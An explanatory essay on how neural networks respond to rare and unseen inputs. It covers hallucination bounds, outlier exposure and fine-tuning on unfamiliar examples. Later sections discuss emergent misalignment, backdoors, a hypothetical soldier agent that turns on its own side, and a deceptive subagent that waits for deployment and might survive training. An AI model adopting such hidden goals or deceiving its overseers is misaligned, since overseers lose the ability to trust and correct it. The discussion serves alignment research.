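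A model could memorise every fact it had seen, including the singletons (facts seen only once), and still be wrong about the people who never appeared, because a guess at a birthday is right once in 365 times. The proof uses the singletons to estimate how many such people there are, and doesn't require the model to get the singletons themselves wrong. Kalai and colleagues also give an algorithm whose error is barely above the singleton rate for a large corpus, so under these assumptions the bound is nearly as high as it could be.

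A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. This doesn't contradict the bound, because such a model declines to answer more often than the training text does, which makes δ large. Ordinary training on text penalises that mismatch, so δ should be small by the end of training. Later training can teach the model to abstain, but it makes the model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage abstaining by giving "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

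The bound extends an earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover questions or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier theorem's error term grows with the size of the corpus and shrinks with the number of plausible statements missing from the corpus, so the theorem is uninformative once the corpus is too large relative to that number.

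In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*) found that the rate of false statements rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples sometimes halved that rate but made the model less well calibrated, as the theory would suggest. The simulations support the theorem under conditions close to its assumptions, but they do not measure how a large commercial model's accuracy varies with how often a fact appears in its training data.

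Many real facts are also less arbitrary than random birthdays. For example, a model may predict a small town's climate from its region. For such facts, the singleton rate still estimates how much is missing from the data, but the model's predictions can be much better than chance.

### What reweighting and resampling can repair

*Reweighting* multiplies the loss on each example of a rare class by a number greater than one. *Resampling* changes how often training draws each class, by repeating rare examples or leaving out common ones. Weighting each class by one over its frequency, or drawing all classes equally often, makes the prior odds between classes even.

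Giving the rare class more weight in training corrects a mismatch between the training data and the developer's purpose. In the tumour model, a weight of 999 on tumour scans moves the cutoff from 3.80 back to 1.50, and the share of missed tumours falls from 79% to 6.7%. This is an improvement if missing a tumour is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, or if tumours will be as common as healthy scans when the system is in use. But if tumours remain at one in a thousand, the total error rate rises from 0.09% to 6.7%, with about 70 false alarms for each tumour found. Juba and Le mention that hospital staff ignore alarms from warning systems with such low precision.

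Reweighting can also help with slow training. Kunstner and colleagues found that giving rare classes more weight improved SGD's performance. The toy problem predicts this because the weight cancels the small factor π_k. They note that reweighting is not a complete solution because it changes the loss that training minimises.

Neither method supplies new information about a rare class. When Van Horn and Perona drew all species equally often, accuracy on the rare birds did not improve. With 10 common species at 1,000 images each, accuracy was 32.1%, compared with 34.2% under ordinary sampling. With 100 common species, it was 33.5%, compared with 38.6%. Equalising the prior odds should have corrected some of the errors in which the network mistook rare birds for common species. But the network probably memorised the ten photographs of each rare species, which it now saw 100 times as often relative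 to the common ones.

Training in two stages is one way around this. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues describe methods that first train the whole network on the original data, then freeze most of it and refit only the last layers with balanced sampling. The network can then learn its features from every image before balanced sampling changes the prior odds. Two-stage training should suit the bird data, where the features had improved but the final predictions favoured common species.

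Juba and Le compared several standard learning methods on imbalanced datasets. Adding more data always improved precision and recall significantly. Resampling often improved them for random forests (large collections of decision trees), but not reliably for the other methods.

Both methods also require the developer to know which examples are rare. In the odd-and-even task, weighting the two labels equally would hardly have helped with the missing nines.

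### Frequency zero

Giving a class with a frequency of 0.001 a weight of 1,000 makes it as influential as an unweighted class that fills the whole dataset. But when a class is absent from the dataset, its term in the average loss is zero at any weight, and there are no examples to repeat by resampling.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. When the prior odds are 0 to 1, no finite amount of evidence can raise them, so a classifier that fits its training distribution perfectly gives an absent class a probability of zero on every training input. If the absent label is one of the network's possible outputs, each training example of another class lowers that label's score. Under SGD, the score drops by less as the label's probability falls. In Kar's model, sign descent lowers an absent token's score by the full learning rate at every step, without limit.

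A network may still correctly label a known class in unfamiliar conditions, such as a pedestrian at night when every training photograph was taken by day. The label "pedestrian" is common, so the prior odds do not rule it out, and what the network learned from the daytime photographs may also apply at night.

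## Can training fix a chosen response to inputs that were never sampled?

A developer with no examples of a particular novel input can still train on other unusual inputs and hope that the response carries over. To prepare a bird classifier for its first drone, the developer might train it to be unsure about kites, balloons and bats. The same-data argument still applies, because two targets that differ only on drones would produce the same network. The method therefore works only for responses that training on kites, balloons and bats tends to extend to drones. Experiments with images, text and language models give some idea of which responses carry over.

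### Training on sample outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to have low confidence on a sample of outliers, then tested them on outliers of other kinds. On familiar images the network learns the usual labels. On the sample outliers it learns to give every class the same probability. The loss is

average of −ln f_y(x) over familiar images + λ × average of H(U, f(x)) over outliers

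where f_y(x) is the probability of the correct label, U gives every class equal probability, and H is the cross-entropy between U and the network's output. With ten classes, H is lowest, at 2.30, when each class gets 10%. An output of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others has an H of 4.15. The experimenters set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

For the CIFAR networks, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. The experimenters removed every picture that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They fine-tuned each trained network with the new loss for ten epochs and used its softmax confidence as the novelty score. The table gives the percentage of familiar images wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the outliers.

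| Test outliers | CIFAR-10, before | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, before | CIFAR-100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 14.4 | 0.7 | 54.3 | 12.1 |
| Two-valued noise | 47.6 | 0.5 | 39.0 | 17.1 |
| Computer-generated blobs | 16.2 | 0.6 | 58.0 | 12.1 |
| Textures | 42.8 | 12.2 | 71.5 | 54.4 |
| House numbers | 28.8 | 4.8 | 69.3 | 42.9 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 47.5 | 17.3 | 70.4 | 49.8 |
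| Scenes (LSUN) | 38.7 | 12.1 | 74.0 | 57.5 |
| The other CIFAR collection | 43.5 | 28.0 | 64.9 | 62.1 |
| Average | 34.9 | 9.5 | 62.7 | 38.5 |

The gain came with very little loss of accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network's error on its own test images rose from 5.16% to 5.27%. A network trained with outliers from the beginning did better on both measures, with an error of 4.26% and an average false-alarm rate of 6.15%.

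Even with the CIFAR pictures removed, the huge web collection probably contains plenty of landscapes and many of the objects in CIFAR-100. The rows for noise and house numbers are therefore better evidence of carry-over than the rows for scenes. A network for reading house numbers, trained with the same web pictures as outliers, also provides good evidence. Its false-alarm rate for detecting icons and emoji fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

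The method also worked on text. A classifier of discussion topics, trained with Wikipedia sentences as outliers, learned to recognise film reviews, emails and eight other kinds of writing as unfamiliar. At a threshold that caught 90% of the unfamiliar texts, the average false-alarm rate fell from 42.4% to 4.9%.

Outlier exposure also helped generative models. For a language model that predicts text one word at a time, it cut the average false-alarm rate at the same threshold from 48.5% to about 1%. The results were weaker for PixelCNN++, which calculates the density of an image. Before outlier exposure, it had an AUROC of 0.16 for telling CIFAR-10 from house numbers, the same reversal that Nalisnick and colleagues found in Glow. Outlier exposure raised this to 0.76, but a threshold that caught 95% of the house numbers still rejected 87% of the familiar CIFAR-10 images.

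### Which outliers teach something general?

Exposure helped least when the test outliers resembled the familiar images. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 contain different objects photographed in much the same way, and exposure barely improved the CIFAR-100 network's ability to tell the two datasets apart. For a network trained on 365 kinds of scene, exposure to ImageNet pictures as outliers reduced the average false-alarm rate from 63.5% to 28.2%, but the rate on photographs of 69 other kinds of scene went from 87.3% to 87.5%.

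The choice of training outliers also mattered. When the experimenters used familiar images distorted by noise, the network quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting anything else. In the text experiments, the outliers worked much better after cleaning made them more like the familiar text. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that without this cleaning, the network can lower the loss by using an easy cue that separates the outliers from the familiar text. A network that learns to detect noise or bad formatting instead of unfamiliarity is using a shortcut, like the networks that learned colour instead of shape.

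More varied outliers make such shortcuts less useful. A CIFAR-10 network trained with outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 78.5% (this measure is high when a detector catches most outliers with few false alarms). The average rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. The number of pictures mattered less, since 50,000 from the web collection worked nearly as well as the larger sample.

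In all these experiments, the target output was the same for every outlier. When classes are equally common, this target is also the optimal constant solution, which outputs often drift towards without any special training. For unequal classes, Hendrycks and colleagues mention the class shares as an alternative to equal probabilities, and those shares are the optimal constant under cross-entropy. So outlier exposure strengthens a response that ordinary training already favours to some extent, and the network only has to detect that an outlier belongs to no known class.

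If each outlier had its own random label instead, no number of training outliers would help the network label a new one.

### Language models and unfamiliar questions

The optimal constant solution of a language model would be a list of word frequencies, which is a useless response to an unfamiliar question. But developers usually fine-tune a language model on examples of questions and good answers after its main training, or *pretraining*, on a large body of text. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that the fine-tuning examples can supply a different fallback. (The lead author also led the work on drift towards the optimal constant.)

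Their hypothesis concerns fine-tuning examples whose answers the pretrained model does not know. The model has little basis for connecting such a question to its correct answer, so the easiest way to lower the loss on these examples as a group is a blind guess that ignores the question:

P_unf = the P that minimises Σ ℓ(P, sᵢ) over the unfamiliar examples

where sᵢ is the training signal for example i, such as the correct answer. This is the formula for the optimal constant solution, restricted to the unfamiliar examples. The hypothesis is that the model learns this guess in fine-tuning and falls back on it when it meets other unfamiliar questions.

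The experiments used the language model Llama 2 7B. For multiple-choice exam questions, the experimenters measured unfamiliarity by how little probability the pretrained model gave the correct answer when prompted with a few worked examples. They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second copy's training data, the familiar questions had the same even spread, but half of the unfamiliar ones had the answer B and half had C.

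Both copies favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the evenly trained copy's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the other copy's approached 50% each for B and C.

A second test used trivia questions and three copies of the model:

- One copy trained on the correct answer to every question.
- The "matched" copy trained on "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions and the correct answer for the rest.
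- The "scattered" copy had as many "I don't know" labels as the matched copy, but on randomly chosen questions.

On unfamiliar test questions, the copy trained on correct answers mostly gave wrong ones, while the matched copy increasingly gave "I don't know". The scattered copy gave a mixture of answers and "I don't know" that did not vary with how familiar the question was. Training therefore had to pair the phrase with unfamiliar questions, not just teach the model to produce it.

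The same thing happened with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores, or *rewards*, for its outputs. A correct multiple-choice answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. A random guess among four letters then earns on average

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75.

For a model that ignores the question, guessing is the better policy if abstaining earns −3, and abstaining is better if it earns 0. Models trained with each reward fell back on the better policy for that reward as questions became unfamiliar, much as the image classifier did with rewards of +1, −4 and 0.

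### Making a reward model pessimistic

Kang and colleagues used this result to make longer answers more accurate. Checking every fact in a biography is slow, so developers often train a second network, a *reward model*, to predict the result. A reward model whose unfamiliar training examples were all true statements predicted that other unfamiliar statements were true, and one whose unfamiliar examples were all false predicted that they were false. The first kind is harmful because it rewards a language model for inventing details.

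The experimenters fine-tuned Llama 2 into a "conservative" reward model, using text that Llama 2 itself had written. Llama 2 tends to make mistakes about subjects it does not know, so most of the unfamiliar examples had low scores. The experimenters trained a standard reward model on text from GPT-3.5, which includes accurate facts that Llama 2 does not know. They then used each reward model in reinforcement learning on two writing tasks. The table gives the average share of stated facts that an automated checker judged true.

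| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The conservative version produced about as many true facts as the standard version and far fewer false ones, so it did not achieve this just by writing less.

The test questions were new only in a limited sense, because they came from the same collections as the fine-tuning questions. The model had therefore trained on many unfamiliar questions in the same format. The results show that a trained response can carry over from some unfamiliar questions to others, but not that it would carry over to a different task. Kang and colleagues also note that many real questions are partly familiar, and that their account doesn't cover those.

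### Emergent misalignment

The developers in the experiments above wanted the response to spread, but responses can also spread unintentionally. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples on one narrow subject leads it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025, using models fine-tuned to write code with security flaws.

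According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families, sizes and methods of fine-tuning, and even with a single *rank-1 adapter*. An adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a small trainable change to them. In the rank-1 case, the change to a layer's output is

(a · h) b

where h is the list of activations entering the layer, and a and b are lists of trainable numbers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the adapter has 8,192 such numbers, compared with 16.8 million weights in the layer. The adapter can only push the layer's output along the single direction b, by an amount that depends on how strongly the input activates a. Later layers can turn that push into different words for different prompts, but there is no room in the adapter for a separate response to every subject.

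The usual misalignment score depends substantially on the judge and threshold used to rate the answers, and it does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, so rates from different experiments are hard to compare. A raw score can also include bad behaviour that the model already had before fine-tuning or that stays within the subject of the training data. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore measures the change from the original model on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

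One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a general character that the model could already play. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes 2025 work on *persona vectors*. To find one, researchers instruct a model to be evil, then to be kind, and take the difference between the resulting activations. Narrow fine-tuning shifted models along these vectors on a wide range of prompts.

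Comparisons between models partly support this. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that earlier studies found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models, and that pushing activations along these directions changed the models' behaviour. In its own experiments, three of the five most important attention heads were in the same positions in every fine-tuned model. Heads in the same position may still do different jobs, which the paper tests separately.

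*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* also describes the finding that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. We would expect this from a bias towards short descriptions. "Give harmful answers" is a shorter rule than "give harmful answers about code and good answers about everything else", and both rules fit equally well if all the fine-tuning examples concern code. But the paper objects to explanations based on personas and internal directions, and argues for studying how similar the fine-tuning data look to the original model.

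*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) examines why narrow fine-tuning makes a model's answers more harmful on some questions than on others. The model's activations before fine-tuning, recorded from the question alone, could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also changed the activations for the training prompts and the unrelated questions in similar ways, with moderate to high overlap. This looks like the spill-over that the kernel formulas describe, in which training on one input changes the output most for inputs that the network represents similarly.

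Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning schedule to see whether training could fit the narrow data without causing the broad harm. They found no strong run with better broad alignment and similar or lower training loss. This suggests the outcome doesn't depend much on chance in this setting, although a search over schedules for one dataset can't rule out a better solution. Researchers still disagree about why narrow data have such broad effects.

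### Does competent behaviour need practice?

A model that fails on a novel input by producing nonsense is usually less dangerous than one that competently does something harmful. The forum thread *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution* quotes an argument by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, about failures of the competent kind:

1. Gradient descent makes a part of a network intelligent only by improving what that part does on training inputs.
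2. A part that does nothing on training inputs, or almost nothing, therefore cannot become intelligent.
3. A competent harmful response to a novel input requires intelligence.
4. So it must use parts of the network that are also active in training, under conditions that make them behave badly.

A small model shows why step 2 is plausible. Suppose a network's output is

g(x) a(x) + (1 − g(x)) b(x)

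where a and b are two subnetworks and g is a gate between 0 and 1. The slope of the loss for any parameter used only in b is proportional to 1 − g(x). If the gate is exactly 1 on every training input, all these slopes are zero, so b keeps its random starting values. If a novel input then switches the gate to 0, the network will produce whatever a random subnetwork produces, which is very unlikely to be a good chess move or a working computer virus.

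The thread's author goes further and concludes from the argument that an agent too far from its training data to be aligned won't act intelligently either. The author gives a possible counterexample, a soldier agent that defects to another army in new conditions but keeps its fighting skills. For instance, if the enemy always attacks from the east during training, the agent might learn to fight whoever is to its east. If the armies then swapped positions, it would attack its own side, using the skill at aiming and taking cover that it learned in training.

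The soldier is hypothetical, but the experiments on goal misgeneralisation contain real cases, such as the agent that skilfully followed its partner through the spheres in the wrong order. These cases refute the author's stronger conclusion but not Christiano's argument, since the agent had practised following a partner. According to one reply in the thread, which makes the same distinction, any working machinery must be active on the training distribution but may serve a different goal elsewhere. Another reply suggests that the abstractions needed for good behaviour may break down sooner than those needed for skill.

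The argument therefore limits which skills a model can use on novel inputs more than it limits how the model will use them. The limit on skills also rules out little for a language model, because pretraining text includes threats, lies and the speech of fictional villains, and a model that predicts this text well has practised producing all of them. Emergent misalignment is consistent with Christiano's argument because the harmful answers need no new skill if the original model could already write them.

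A change of goal might also be hard to find by inspecting the network. The soldier's fighting machinery is visible on any training input, but the difference between "fight the enemy" and "fight whoever is to the east" has no effect until the armies swap positions. The reply about working machinery also expresses pessimism about finding an arbitrary *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, before anyone has seen the trigger.

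### Handing control to another program

Another commenter in the thread proposed avoiding the problem by not relying on the trained response. An *autoencoder*, a network trained to compress its inputs and reconstruct them, would check each new input. If too much of the input couldn't be compressed, a simpler program would take over and bring the machine to a controlled stop. In the commenter's example, a factory robot chasing a dropped part opens an emergency exit. Its autoencoder was trained only on views of the inside of the factory, so it fails to compress the sky and buildings, and the robot stops.

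Here the developer chooses the response by hand, and only the detector has to generalise, but it may still fail to do so. In a reply to the proposal, a commenter imagined a new machine on the factory floor with some AI features. It might look enough like the old machines for the autoencoder to compress it well, even though the robot had never trained alongside another AI system. The compressed description could also match the wrong familiar situation, and the robot would then continue with the wrong behaviour.

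### Would training wear away a component that only waits?

Cohen and Hutter argue that gradient descent would repurpose the scheming part of a deceptive imitator. They divide the network into a *subimitator*, which computes what a person would do, and a *subagent*, which has its own goal and waits for deployment. During training, a constant "yes" could replace the subagent's approval, freeing the subagent's parameters for other uses, such as spotting exceptions that the subimitator misses.

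The subagent could try to protect itself by choosing outputs that leave its parameters unchanged. Cohen and Hutter reply that it must either approve fully or not. If it doesn't, the imitation gets worse and training changes the subagent. If it does, the gradient still has a component for every parameter, and a single choice can't make all of them zero.

The two parts might also share parameters. Cohen and Hutter compare this case to a network that names the subject of an image or the artist of a recording. If training continues on images alone, the parameters become better suited to images and the network gradually loses its ability to name artists. They expect a subagent to fade in the same way, as its parameters specialise in imitation. They acknowledge that the argument depends on the network's design.

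The gate model shows one way training could fail. Let a be the imitation, b the waiting behaviour and g the approval. If g is exactly 1 throughout training, the loss has no slope with respect to b, so training neither improves nor degrades b. A real gate would probably let a little of b through. If 1 − g is 0.00005, the slopes for b are 20,000 times smaller than they would be with the gate fully open to b. As long as the imitation is the better of the two outputs, gradient descent will also push g closer to 1, which further protects b from change.

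Weight decay would remove b even with a closed gate. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a penalty strength of 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies an otherwise unused weight by 0.9999. After 10,000 steps the weight is 37% of its original value, and after 100,000 steps it is below 0.005%. Something similar may happen in real networks. In the experiments with bracket strings, the few networks that seemed to retain a rule from early training and suppress it only on familiar strings had all trained without weight decay. But those networks had a single layer, and the retained rule needed only the first bracket.

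It is also hard to see how b would become competent under the gate model. If b never affects the output in training, Christiano's argument applies and b stays random. A capable subagent would have to develop while its computations were useful, perhaps earlier in training, and then survive after they stopped being useful. Persona vectors suggest that unwanted behaviour can survive for some time, since models trained to be helpful still have an "evil" direction that an instruction or a little fine-tuning can activate. This is weak evidence about subagents, because understanding cruel characters is useful for reading and writing fiction, so training favours keeping that ability. A subagent that doesn't affect the output during training has no such use.

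### Rules and lists

The responses that carried over in these experiments were all *rules*, by which we mean simple functions of features the network already had or could easily learn. The image classifiers learned to give low-confidence predictions when familiar features were missing, and Llama 2 learned to output "I don't know" when the subject was unfamiliar. In emergent misalignment, the response seems to be a general tendency that varies in strength from one prompt to another. We will use *list* for a response that gives each unseen input its own value, unrelated to the others.

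Suppose a predictor's output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of 1,000 fixed features and w is a list of 1,000 weights. Training w on some inputs also determines the output on every other input. If each weight is a 16-bit number, w has 2^16,000 possible settings, but there are 2^1,000,000 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to a million unseen inputs, so the predictor can produce almost none of these assignments. A larger network that also learns its features could represent many more of them, but nothing in its training data would favour the right assignment over the others.

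The trivia experiment comes closest to a direct comparison. The matched and scattered copies had equal numbers of "I don't know" labels. The matched copy's labels followed a rule based on familiarity, and the rule carried over to new questions. The scattered copy's labels followed no rule, and only the approximate rate of "I don't know" answers carried over, with no pattern in which questions got them.

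The claim about lists follows from the same-data argument, so it needs no experiment. The claim about rules is an empirical generalisation with known exceptions. For example, "Be unsure about any scene that isn't one of these 365 kinds" is a simple rule in English, but outlier exposure failed to teach it for the 69 other kinds of scene. The relevant features are the ones the network uses, which a developer may not know.

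This distinction is easy to abuse, because when a response fails to carry over, we can always say afterwards that the network lacked the right feature. The best evidence therefore comes from studies that measured a feature before fine-tuning and used it to predict which inputs the response would reach. Kang and colleagues used the pretrained model's errors, and Zhang and colleagues used activations from before the narrow fine-tuning. In both studies, the experimenters already knew what the response was when they made these predictions. Predicting the response itself from the training data is harder, because a model trained on harmful code could learn either "write harmful code" or "be harmful".
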